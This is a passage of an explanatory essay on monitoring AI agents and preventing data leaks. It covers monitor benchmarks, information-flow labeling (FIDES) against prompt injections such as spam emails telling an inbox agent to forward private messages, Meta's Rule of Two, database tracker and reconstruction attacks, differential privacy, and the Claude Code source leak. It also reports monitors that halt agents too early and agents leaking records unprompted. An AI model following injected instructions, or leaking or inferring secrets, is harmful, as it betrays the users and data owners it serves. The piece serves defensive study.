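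The most damaging comparison for SafetyDrift is with a rule that uses only the type of task. Suppose a monitor flags every communication and data-handling task before it starts, and no others. Across all 357 traces, it would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 harmless traces (11.7%), which is about the same as SafetyDrift's score on its test set. The study therefore gives little reason to think that tracking the agent's steps improves much on knowing the type of task.

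A better test would use only communication tasks and have the agent clean the data properly in about half of them. SafetyDrift's data has no harmless communication traces, so it can't show how often the monitor raises false alarms on these tasks, where monitoring would matter most.

The language model's poor result also calls for some caution, but it fits with other evidence that a longer record doesn't automatically produce a better verdict. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained to label content safe or unsafe, on pairs of trajectories with identical messages and an identical final action. Only the description of the tool that the agent called differed, which made one of the two trajectories unsafe. The guards received this description, but their verdicts were no better than chance. A simple statistical readout of the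 guards' internal activity, however, ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, which shows that the relevant difference was represented inside the models even though their verdicts didn't reflect it.

### Stepping in at the right time

SafetyDrift counts early warning as an advantage, but a warning can also come too early. If a monitor stops an agent whenever it opens a sensitive file, the agent won't finish much legitimate work.

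Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,139 simulated trajectories in *PASTABench*. In each one, they marked the turn where the first sign of danger appears and the turn where continuing would cause irreversible harm. For example, the first sign might be a warning that some files are critical assets, and the harmful turn might be a command that deletes them all without confirmation. The monitor follows the trajectory turn by turn and should stop the agent between those two points.

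The best of the 16 language models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, stopped the agent in time and named the right type of danger in 40.74% of trajectories. On average, the models stopped the agent too late in only 0.44% of trajectories, but stopped it before there was any sign of danger in 46.61%.

The models seem to stop too early partly because they react to alarming words. Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones and ran the test again. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the monitor, 115 stops that had come before anything went wrong now fell in the correct window.

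The 40.74% understates how well GPT-4o judges timing, because a well-timed stop doesn't count if the model identifies the wrong type of danger. GPT-4o's narrow lead over Gemini 3 Pro (39.42%) means very little, because GPT-4o was the main annotator of the correct turns, although a second model and human reviewers checked its work. Today's strongest models are newer than all 16 in the comparison and may do better.

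A bigger limitation is that every trajectory in PASTABench leads to a hazard, so the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would interrupt an entirely harmless task. But a monitor that stops agents before there is any evidence of danger would presumably interrupt many harmless tasks too.

### Tracking where data came from

A monitor can track the data itself instead of predicting where a trajectory is heading. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that does this by attaching two labels to every piece of data. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source.

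When the agent combines data, the label on the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. Ordinary software checks the labels before each call. It allows an email to be sent only if every recipient may read the contents. It allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. This second policy protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will follow them.

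Labels solve the problem of the lunch email in principle, because an email that wasn't influenced by the contract doesn't carry the contract's label. But once a language model has read both, it is hard to tell how the contract influenced the email. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that methods for tracking data through conventional programs may have no matching text to follow, because a language model summarizes, translates and absorbs what it reads. Data can also affect a decision without appearing in the output, as when an agent runs a tool only if an email contains the word "urgent". The safe assumption is that everything the model writes after reading a secret carries the secret's label, but this blocks the lunch email again.

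FIDES avoids this by keeping some of the data away from the model that makes the decisions. Suppose a user wants the agent to summarize the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The main model calls the tool that reads email, but receives only a name that stands for the result. It then calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the result. The summary also gets a name, which the main model uses to send it without ever receiving the text of the emails. An instruction hidden in one of the emails could spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the main model forward the mailbox to a stranger.

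CaMeL, another design from 2025, uses a similar separation. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), it isolates control flow (which steps the agent takes) from data flow (the content that passes through those steps). This restricts how outside content can influence what the agent does.

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. Roughly, as long as the agent takes the same steps, changing the secret data can't change what outsiders observe. The guarantee doesn't cover what outsiders can infer from the steps themselves. If an agent books a flight only when a confidential memo approves a merger, anyone who learns of the booking learns something about the memo.

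A stronger guarantee, called non-interference, would rule this out. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after any call that might read a secret. This would bring back the rule in Schneider's two-state automaton. They accept some indirect leakage to keep the agent usable, even though an outsider may be able to piece a secret together from many small hints, as the next case shows.

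### The cost in blocked work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, and prompt injections designed to hijack those tasks. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With the checks on, no injection that violated the policies succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES.

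The setup partly explains the zero. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real operator has to guess where attacks will come from. All of the attacks also involve an outsider, whereas the agent with the customer records leaked them by itself. FIDES's confidentiality policy would apply to that case too, if someone had labeled the records correctly.

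The share of tasks completed when there was no attack shows what the checks cost:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data behind names recovers many of the tasks lost to the checks, except in travel, where GPT-4o often handled the names badly. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1, a better model. But no model can recover the tasks that the policy is meant to forbid. Many of the banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is also what a prompt injection needs the agent to do.

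*SPA* (2026) reports a less favorable trade-off on the same benchmark, for an agent that plans its steps in advance. Adding data-flow control cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, while the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 0.4% to zero. An operator would have to value the guarantee itself very highly to accept that loss, since attacks rarely succeeded without the control.

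Data-flow tracking interferes less with an agent's work if a failed check leads to a question instead of a refusal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compared an agent that needs human approval for every consequential call with agents that track labels and need approval only when a call fails the policy. The agents with labels asked 1.5 to 2.6 times less often and completed just as many tasks. This may be the best practical argument for data-flow tracking, because people quickly stop reading permission prompts. In *APPA* (2026), when the monitor blocks a call, the system also identifies which missing step or approval would make the call acceptable.

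### Meta's Rule of Two

Labeling all of a company's data is a lot of work. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler rule, which restricts what an agent can do within one session. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
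- [C] It changes things or communicates with the outside.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages a user's inbox. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties, so removing any one defeats it. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or require a person to check each draft before it goes to an untrusted recipient.

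An agent may change its combination of capabilities during a session. For example, it can begin by browsing the web, then gain access to internal systems once its ability to communicate has been permanently switched off. This one-way switch is again a single bit of memory, but the developer uses it to remove a capability in advance, so no person or program has to judge individual emails later.

The rule is easy to apply, but it excludes many useful agents. An inbox assistant is much less useful if it can't read mail from strangers, or can't reply without approval. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or some other reliable check. It acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that human approval works poorly for background jobs.

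The Rule of Two also permits the leak that began this section. An agent with properties [B] and [C] reads only trusted inputs, has access to private data and can send email. It can mistakenly include raw customer records in a summary it emails without breaking the rule. Meta lists agent mistakes among the dangers that the rule doesn't address. A confidentiality label on the records would stop that email if someone had attached the label and the recipient wasn't a permitted reader.

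## Harmless answers that together reveal a secret

A confidentiality label protects the records it marks, but many systems also release figures calculated from those records. The owner approves each figure because it describes a group. Suppose a company lets managers look up average salaries, but only for groups of five or more people. A manager looks up a team of ten and gets an average of $62,000. The manager then looks up the same team without its newest member and gets $60,000. The ten people earn $620,000 in total and the nine earn $540,000, so the newest member earns $80,000.

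Both questions comply with the rule. The manager asked the same kind of question twice, so there is no telltale pair of different actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email. A monitor with one bit of memory could prevent the leak only by blocking every salary question after the first.

Regular reports can reveal a secret even when nobody asks a question. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes an employer that pays for health benefits and regularly receives a count of the employees getting prenatal care. If the count goes up by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is getting prenatal care.

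Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s. They have proved that checking questions one at a time fails, and they have found a remedy and proved that it works.

### Why minimum group sizes fail

A system that sets a minimum group size for the questions it answers must also set a maximum, refusing questions about groups that leave out only one or two people. Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, show why with an invented college department of 12 people, in which Dodd is the only female computer science professor. The salaries of all 12 add up to $194,000, and those of everyone except Dodd add up to $179,000, so Dodd earns $15,000.

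That still doesn't protect Dodd. Suppose the system answers only about groups of 2 to 10 people. The five women earn $90,000 in total, and the four women who aren't computer science professors earn $75,000. The difference is again $15,000.

This attack has to be planned around Dodd, but Denning and colleagues found a version that works on anyone. It needs one medium-sized group, which they call a general tracker. In this department, "men" will do:

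- Men earn $104,000 and women earn $90,000, which makes $194,000 for everyone.
- "Men, plus any female computer science professor" earn $119,000.
- "Women, plus any female computer science professor" earn $90,000, since Dodd is already among the women.

The last two figures add up to $209,000. That sum counts Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone, $194,000, leaves Dodd's salary of $15,000. The smallest group in these questions has five people.

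If the system refuses queries about groups smaller than *k* or larger than *n* − *k*, where *n* is the number of people in the database, then any group of between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people is a general tracker. In a database of 1,000 people with a minimum of five, any group of 10 to 990 people works. Raising the minimum to more than a quarter of the database rules out general trackers, but a variant that uses two groups still works for minimums up to a third. Denning and colleagues concluded that limits strict enough to matter would make the database useless as a source of statistics and still not secure the records.

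Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) pointed out in *Secure Databases* that the access controls of the time, including advanced ones that tracked where data had come from, kept no history of the information already given out. The label-tracking designs for AI agents have the same gap if somebody has cleared each salary average for release, because the label "managers may see this" would be correct for both averages.

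A database therefore can't both give exact statistics about arbitrary groups and keep every record secret. Its owner can make the answers less exact or refuse some questions based on earlier answers.

### How much noise it takes

Adding random error, or noise, makes answers less exact. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim worked out how much noise is needed by introducing an attack, described in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, that recovers nearly everyone's secret from noisy answers to simple questions.

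Suppose each of *n* people may have an illness, and the attacker can ask how many people in any group have it. Each answer is wrong by at most *E*. The attacker asks about every possible group, then searches for a list of who is ill and who is healthy that agrees with every answer to within *E*. At least one such list exists, because the true list does.

Any list the attacker finds must be close to the truth. Among the healthy people whom the list wrongly marks as ill, the true count of ill people is zero, so the system's answer for that group was at most *E*, and the group can contain at most 2*E* people. By the same reasoning, the list wrongly marks at most 2*E* ill people as healthy. It therefore contains at most 4*E* mistakes. With 1,000 people and answers that are off by up to 5, the attacker classifies at least 980 people correctly.

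Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that a real computer can carry out. To stop it, the noise must grow at least in proportion to √*n*, which means errors on the order of 1,000 for a database of a million people. Dwork and Roth generalized this in their textbook as a law that "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

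The number of questions matters as much as the accuracy of the answers. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) summarizes follow-up work showing that much less noise is enough if users can ask far fewer questions than there are people in the database. The error from the noise can then be smaller than the sampling error already expected in the data.

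### When a refusal gives the answer away

The other option, called query auditing, is to give exact answers, keep a record of them, and refuse any question whose answer would reveal a secret when combined with earlier answers. This would block the manager's second salary question. But in 2005 Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed that a refusal can itself reveal the secret.

Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives an example with three secret numbers. A user asks for their sum and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the system refuses. If the largest were 6, the user couldn't tell which of the three it was, so the system would have answered. Answering is dangerous only if the largest is 5, because then all three must be 5. The user can therefore work out all three numbers from the refusal.

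In another of Shmatikov's examples, the secrets are numbers between 0 and 100, like exam scores, and the system must not let anyone work out a score to within one point. A user asks for the sum of Ann's and Bob's scores, and the system refuses. The user can infer that both scores are close to 0 or both are close to 100, since any other sum would leave enough doubt for the system to answer. The user then asks for the sum of Bob's and Carol's scores and gets 50. Bob's score can't be near 100, so the user now knows that Ann's and Bob's are near 0 and Carol's is near 50, though the system answered only one question.

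In Kenthapadi and colleagues' solution, the system doesn't use the secret data to decide whether to answer. It refuses whenever the new answer would be revealing for *some* data that fits the earlier answers, even if the actual data would be safe. Users could have predicted the refusal, so they learn nothing from it. In the first example, the system would always refuse to give the largest number after giving the sum. The drawback is that it refuses many questions it could have answered safely.

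Auditing also can't account for information the system doesn't have. The manager might already know nine of the salaries from the staff. Two managers might each ask one of the questions and share the answers, and an auditor that keeps a separate history for each user would approve both questions. Auditing therefore depends on linkage, the ability to tell that separate actions serve one purpose.

### A budget in place of a gate

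Dwork and colleagues combined noise with a limit on the total. Their method, which researchers now call differential privacy, starts from two databases *x* and *x*′ that are identical except for one person's record. Let *M*(*x*) be the noisy answer that the system gives when the database is *x*. The system satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every possible answer *t*,

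|ln( Pr[*M*(*x*) = *t*] / Pr[*M*(*x*′) = *t*] )| ≤ ε.

Changing one person's record can raise or lower the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1. Suppose a snoop knows every other record and thinks the remaining person is equally likely to be ill or healthy. After one answer at ε = 0.1, the snoop can be at most 52.5% sure either way. At ε = 2, the limit is 88%.

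The noise has to be large enough to hide the most that one record could change the answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, and at ε = 0.1 the standard method then adds an average error of 10. Suppose the salary system caps recorded salaries at $200,000. One record can then change a total by up to $200,000, so the average error in a total is $2 million. This makes the average error in the average salary only $200 for 10,000 employees, but $200,000 for a team of ten. Differential privacy would therefore protect the newest member of the team only by making the team's average salary useless.

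The guarantee covers only what a person's own record adds. If the database shows that smokers get more heart disease, an insurer can draw conclusions about a known smoker, even if that smoker was never in the database.

This can replace a gate because the losses add up predictably. If twenty answers each have ε = 0.1, each can shift the probabilities by a factor of at most e^0.1. Multiplying the twenty factors gives e², so the total ε is at most 2.0. Dwork and colleagues proved that such a limit holds even when the user chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. The limit also doesn't depend on what the user already knows. Steinke notes that organizations holding data on the same people don't need to coordinate to get a guarantee, although their losses still add up.

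An operator can therefore set a limit on total privacy loss in advance. In lecture slides published by OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, each question has a stated privacy loss. If that loss fits within what remains of the limit, the system answers and subtracts it. Otherwise, the system refuses to answer. A refusal depends only on the losses so far and never on the secret data, which avoids the problem that Kenthapadi and colleagues found.

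The system treats every answer as slightly harmful and limits the total harm, instead of identifying the harmful question. The limit applies whether the manager was snooping or planning next year's salaries.

### A tighter bound on the total

Adding up the privacy loss from each answer soon gives a large total. No smaller total can be guaranteed in every case, because Steinke gives an example in which the loss reaches the full sum. But in that example the noise has to point the same way in every answer, which for twenty answers happens about once in a million times. Usually some of the noise points towards the truth and some away from it, so the losses partly cancel.

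An operator who accepts a small failure probability δ can use a bound that takes advantage of this. Smith (2025), in *Advanced Composition*, gives it for *k* answers:

ε_total = ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

When ε is small, the first term dominates, and it grows with the square root of the number of answers. With δ set to one in a million, the two bounds compare like this:

| Answers at ε = 0.1 each | Simple addition | Tighter bound |
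|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21.6 |

The operator can use whichever bound is tighter, which for twenty answers is the one from simple addition. Dwork points out in *Differential privacy* that a loose bound forces the operator to be more cautious than necessary, which makes the data much less useful when there are many answers.

### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after its own staff had reconstructed individual records from the tables published for 2010. In June 2021 it set the privacy budget for the redistricting data, the local counts that states use to draw voting districts, at ε = 19.61. It assigned 17.14 of this to tables about people and 2.47 to tables about housing. About 35% of the budget for tables about people went to states, 31% to groups of blocks and only 4% to individual blocks, so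 the block counts are the noisiest. The Bureau added no noise to each state's total population, which determines the state's seats in Congress.

A budget of 19.61 is so high that, in theory, one person's record could change the probability of the published tables by a factor of more than 300 million. Real attackers may get nowhere near this limit, but at that level the formula alone gives people little reassurance.

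The budget was high largely because data users wanted accuracy. The Bureau had used a budget of 12.2 in an April 2021 trial version and raised it after users complained. Christopher Kenny and colleagues at Harvard tested the trial data and found that it tended to undercount areas with a mix of races or party supporters. They also argued that states couldn't use it to draw districts with equal populations, as courts require. Much of the bias came from the Bureau's later corrections, which removed negative counts and made the tables add up, rather than from the noise itself. Local planners and demographers complained that figures for small places could be badly wrong. The Bureau advised combining blocks into larger areas, but that is of little use to someone who needs figures for one village.

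People have to settle this dispute, because the formula shows only how much privacy is lost when a table is made more accurate. Somebody still has to decide whether the table is worth that loss, and which other tables should become less accurate to compensate.

### When the budget runs out

Once a system has used up its privacy budget, it must stop answering new questions about the same people. It can repeat old answers, because a copy of a noisy figure reveals nothing new. Waiting doesn't restore privacy, since everyone who received an answer still has it. If a company resets its budget to 2.0 every month, the limit on the total privacy loss after a year is 24.

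This makes the remedy unpopular. Honest analysts use up the budget as fast as snoops do, and a careless colleague can use up everyone else's share. A company that has a useful database but no budget left will be tempted to raise the limit. Each increase may look small, so approving them one at a time would bring back the original problem.

### Agents that answer in sentences

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether AI agents can avoid giving answers that are harmless individually but together reveal a secret.

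In their main example, one agent can look up customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. John is probably worried about having heart trouble, which none of the agents disclosed. Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios of this kind, with some combinations that expose a secret and others that are harmless and useful. They compared three approaches:

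| How the agents decide | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each reasons step by step about the question | 31–39% for two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Each also tries to infer what the questioner is after | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| They pool their records of the conversation and vote, and one vote is enough to block | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Pooling the records seems clearly worthwhile, because it blocks nearly as many sensitive questions as guessing at motives and interferes less with harmless work. The attacker had the unusual advantage of a correct plan for what to ask each agent, so the baseline leakage is close to a worst case. But the defenders also had an advantage under both of the stronger defenses, because they received a list of the sensitive pieces of information, which few companies could write. The models were Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5,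 and newer models may be better at both attacking and defending.

Even the pooled defense still judges one question at a time. Each agent sees a longer history, but nobody keeps a running total, and about one sensitive question in ten gets an answer. An attacker who could try ten times, with an independent 10% chance each time, would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts might make the agents more suspicious, but Patil and colleagues' design doesn't guarantee that.

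Some evidence suggests that slow accumulation isn't the main way agents leak secrets today. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 trajectories for up to 20 turns and recorded when each protected value first came out. Most came out early. Of the 86 first disclosures through tools, 55 happened between the first and third turns. Agents that reveal a secret almost immediately need better basic checks before a budget. However, the study counted protected values that agents disclosed outright, so it would not count a secret like John's, which an outsider infers from facts that nobody thought to protect.

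The same study found that agents leaked information through tool-call arguments and notes saved to memory, so a budget that covered only their messages would undercount the leaks.

The bigger obstacle is deciding what to count. The parameter ε measures how much one record changes the probability of an answer, and a database designer can control this by choosing the noise added to answers. Suppose an agent writes "Maria is on medical leave" with probability 0.9 when its files contain that fact, and with probability one in a million when they don't. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 13.7, so this one sentence would use almost seven times a total budget of 2.0.

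The agent could reveal less with each answer only by being less reliable. Smith describes a standard method called randomized response, which gives the true answer to a yes/no question with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 0.1, the agent would tell the truth about Maria's leave 52.5% of the time, too rarely to be a useful assistant. Many of an agent's tasks also concern one person, such as telling a customer where a parcel is, but differential privacy is meant to prevent answers from depending on one person's record.

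A measure of information also can't capture everything that people mean by privacy. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out that sending the right data to the wrong recipient, or for the wrong purpose, can violate someone's privacy even if it leaks nothing in the mathematical sense. The same sentence about Maria's leave may be necessary to send to her manager but a breach if sent to a client. The survey mentions formal work that limits how leakage accumulates along a chain of agents, but to apply such a limit, an operator must first measure how much each agent leaks, and there is no agreed way to do that for free text.

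As a cruder limit, an operator could restrict an agent to fixed replies on a sensitive subject and cap their number, without having to judge how revealing each one is. Twenty yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2²⁰ possibilities, or about a million, which is just enough to identify a six-digit passcode. If the agent may also refuse, each reply has three possible values and thirteen replies can be enough. The cap would not work for ordinary emails, because a single paragraph can contain many passcodes. It must also apply to the combined total for everyone who might pool their answers, much as banking law adds up a customer's cash deposits. Otherwise, an attacker could get more answers by opening a new session or account.

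## The leaked source code of Claude Code

Secrets can also leak all at once, in which case limiting the number of small answers wouldn't help. On March 31, 2026, a security researcher announced that Anthropic had published the source code of Claude Code in a routine update.

Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code shipped with its source map, a debugging file that links a program's compressed code back to the source code programmers wrote. Companies that want to keep their source code private usually ship only the compressed version, which has no comments and uses shortened names. According to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, the file was 59.8 megabytes and exposed about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. The software Anthropic used to build the package creates source maps by default, and the list of files to leave out didn't cover them.

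Anthropic told Axios that the leak was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" (*Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that the release process has a few manual steps and that the team got one of them wrong (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor the press has blamed an AI agent.

*Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026) finds evidence of a leak only for the code behind one build of one product, although some posts claimed that all of Anthropic's internal code had leaked. Anthropic said the release exposed no customer data or credentials, and it didn't include the weights of any Claude model.

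### A check that would have worked

Checking the package's contents could have stopped the release. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) suggests listing the only files allowed in the package, or doing a trial run that shows which files would be published. The source map would have been hard to miss because of its size. It was more than four times as large as the 13.2-megabyte main program in a version Anthropic released a few days later.

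However, a gate that receives only the publishing command would have had no reason to block it, because the command is the same for every release. A careful expert shown only the command would approve it, but would refuse if shown the list of files. Unlike the case of the two emails with the same attachment name, this one doesn't require the gate to remember earlier steps, only to open the package.

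*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a security researcher who suspected that someone had taken a shortcut that bypassed the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the release passed every check that was supposed to apply to it, which is not much more reassuring. Claude Code had also leaked in a similar way in February 2025, so the danger was foreseeable.

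### How far the copies spread

Anthropic distributed the package through npm, a public registry from which developers download software. It released the faulty version at 22:36 UTC on March 30, according to the registry's records, which *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* reproduces. The researcher, Chaofan Shou, posted the discovery on X by 08:23 UTC the next morning, according to the time in OODA Loop's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked*. Anthropic published a replacement at 23:32 UTC that day, almost 25 hours after the faulty version. The records don't include the time when Anthropic withdrew the faulty version, but it was available for nearly ten hours at least, and perhaps for about a day.

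Anyone who installed the update during the first ten hours already had the file. Within hours of Shou's post, copies appeared on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

Published counts of the copies differ a lot. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks (users' own copies of a GitHub project) by the time Anthropic removed the package. The Hacker News (2026) gives 82,000 forks for a single project. Timing probably explains part of the difference. Some of the forks may also be of a rewrite, because heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026) notes that a project that first held the leaked code later held a rewrite of it. Neither count includes copies on people's own computers. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* also mentions copies on decentralized platforms that don't respond to takedown notices.

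### The attempt to take it back

Anthropic sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets a copyright holder have a website remove material without first going to court. The notice listed one project and 96 forks, but GitHub disabled about 8,100 projects.

GitHub had promised in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) not to disable forks automatically unless a takedown notice explicitly included them. But if a network has more than 100 projects, and the copyright holder alleges that most of the forks infringe as much as the original, GitHub applies the notice to the whole network. Anthropic's notice made that allegation.

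The network evidently also included forks, unrelated to the leak, of a public Claude Code project that Anthropic maintains. One developer lost a fork whose only change was an edit to a skill, a file of instructions for the agent. Another lost a fork with only skills, examples and documentation. Cherny said the extra takedowns were unintentional, and a colleague blamed "a communication mistake", according to *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to the 97 listed projects so that GitHub could restore the rest.

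The takedown went wrong in much the same way as the release. The notice listed 97 projects, but because of a single allegation about the forks, GitHub removed more than 80 times as many. A reviewer who checked only the list would have found nothing wrong with it. Anthropic had some warning, because GitHub (2025) had applied an earlier Anthropic notice to a network of 438 projects under the same rule. Unlike the release, the mistaken takedowns could be reversed because GitHub still had the projects, although their owners lost access in the meantime.

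Takedowns also did little about rewrites. On the night of the leak, a developer named Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language, Python, and published it as Claw-Code. Evren, who writes about the law of AI products, reports that it collected 100,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, in one day. Jin later produced a version in a third language, Rust.

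Claw-Code was still online on April 30, when Jenkins (2026) reviewed the legal position in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. No court has decided whether a rewrite like this infringes copyright. It is also unclear whether Anthropic holds a copyright in all of the original code, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of it and US law protects only work with a human author.

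Even a complete win in court would only have let Anthropic remove the public copies and perhaps the rewrites. People who had studied the design would still know how it works.

Within 24 hours of the leak, criminals had also set up GitHub pages offering "leaked Claude Code" downloads that contained Vidar, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. Trend Micro found 104 projects with related keywords created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two of them spread malware. Not all of this harm can fairly be attributed to the leak, since the same group had probably been running the scheme since February under the names of more than 25 other products, and would presumably have used a different bait without the leak.

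### Three kinds of disclosed information

How much a disclosure costs in the long run depends on whether the information stays useful to the people who have it.

Some leaked information can be made useless. For example, the owner of a leaked password can change it so that the old one no longer works. In an unrelated attack on the night of the release, criminals put malware into a package that Claude Code depends on, and The Hacker News passed on advice that anyone affected should replace all their passwords and keys. Replacing a key prevents further use of it, but doesn't recover data that a thief has already used it to copy.

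Other information loses its value with time. If a company plans to announce a merger on Friday, a leak of the date on Monday is a serious problem, but by Saturday the date is public anyway. Axios considered the product roadmap the most important new information in the leak. The code contained dozens of apparently finished features that Anthropic hadn't released, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away. Each feature stops being a secret when Anthropic releases it, but competitors keep any head start they gained in the meantime.

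The third kind stays sensitive. A patient can't change a past diagnosis, and an employer who learns of it may remember it for decades. The weights of an AI model, the numbers it learned in training, will still run the same model years later. Source code falls between the second and third kinds. Anthropic released four more versions of Claude Code within five days, so the details of 2.1.88 soon went out of date, but a program's overall design changes much more slowly.

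The leaked code also showed Claude Code's defenses, including the permission checks on about 40 tools and the way it condenses long conversations. Straiker, a security company, warned that attackers could now write hostile instructions designed to survive the condensing. But a commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that anyone could already read the compressed program, which contained the instructions to the model as plain text. A determined attacker could have learned much of this before March 31. The leak made it far easier, but it probably wasn't a disaster for Anthropic.

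An operator's list of secrets is therefore more useful if it records what could be done about each one after a leak. A gate can be less strict for a key that someone can replace within minutes than for a patient's file, even if both are labeled "confidential".

### Who can make a copy

The harm also depends on who can download the package. If Anthropic had published version 2.1.88 to a private registry that only its employees could use, the source map would have been a nuisance. The publishing command can be the same for a public or a private registry, because a setting stored elsewhere determines where the package goes.

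The same problem arises with storage. Axios and InfoQ report that the source map pointed to an archive of the full source code in Anthropic's cloud storage, where outsiders could download it. The command that saved the archive there would have looked the same if the storage had been private. Less than a week earlier, Anthropic had exposed close to 3,000 other files, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model, through the system that manages its website. Uploading a draft to such a system is ordinary, but here it disclosed the draft because people outside the company could open the files.

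A gate for disclosures must therefore check whether everyone who can read the destination when the command runs is allowed to see what is being sent. FIDES, a Microsoft design that attaches labels to data, does this kind of check for email recipients. Anyone can read a public registry, so the gate should allow only files cleared for public release.

The compressed program and the source map are both made from the secret source code, so both would automatically inherit its "secret" label and the gate would block every release. Someone at Anthropic would have to clear the compressed program, but not the source map, for publication each time. That would bring back a manual step, though a better one than approving a command, because the person would be deciding about particular files.

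Delaying the release by a day would have helped only if someone at Anthropic had used the time to look inside the package. Railway's 48-hour delay gives its customers time to undo a deletion, and a customer notices fairly quickly when a database is missing. An extra file in a package doesn't break anything, and the person who raised the alarm about this one was an outsider who could see it only because it was already public.

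### Moonshot's precaution before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro

A company that knows it can't recall something can reduce the harm before publishing it. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it introduced in October 2026. It planned to publish the weights by November 4, which would let anyone with enough computing power run and modify the model.

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch how people use the model, block abusive customers and improve its safeguards. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that a developer loses much of this control once the weights have spread. Other people can then remove any safety filters the developer added. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse," The Decoder reported.

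Moonshot therefore tried to limit what the model learned. During development, it found material about cyberattacks in both the text the model learned from and the practice tasks that rewarded it for succeeding. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed this material from both and kept the general programming material. It then tested the released model and a similar version trained without the restrictions on finding and exploiting software flaws. The released model scored 81.0% and the unrestricted version 90.5%.

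The precaution had a modest effect. The released model fails about twice as often, 19% of the time instead of 9.5%. It still outperforms its predecessor, so the precaution slowed the growth of this ability without stopping it. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model on the missing material. The comparison doesn't measure how much that would cost or how well it would work.

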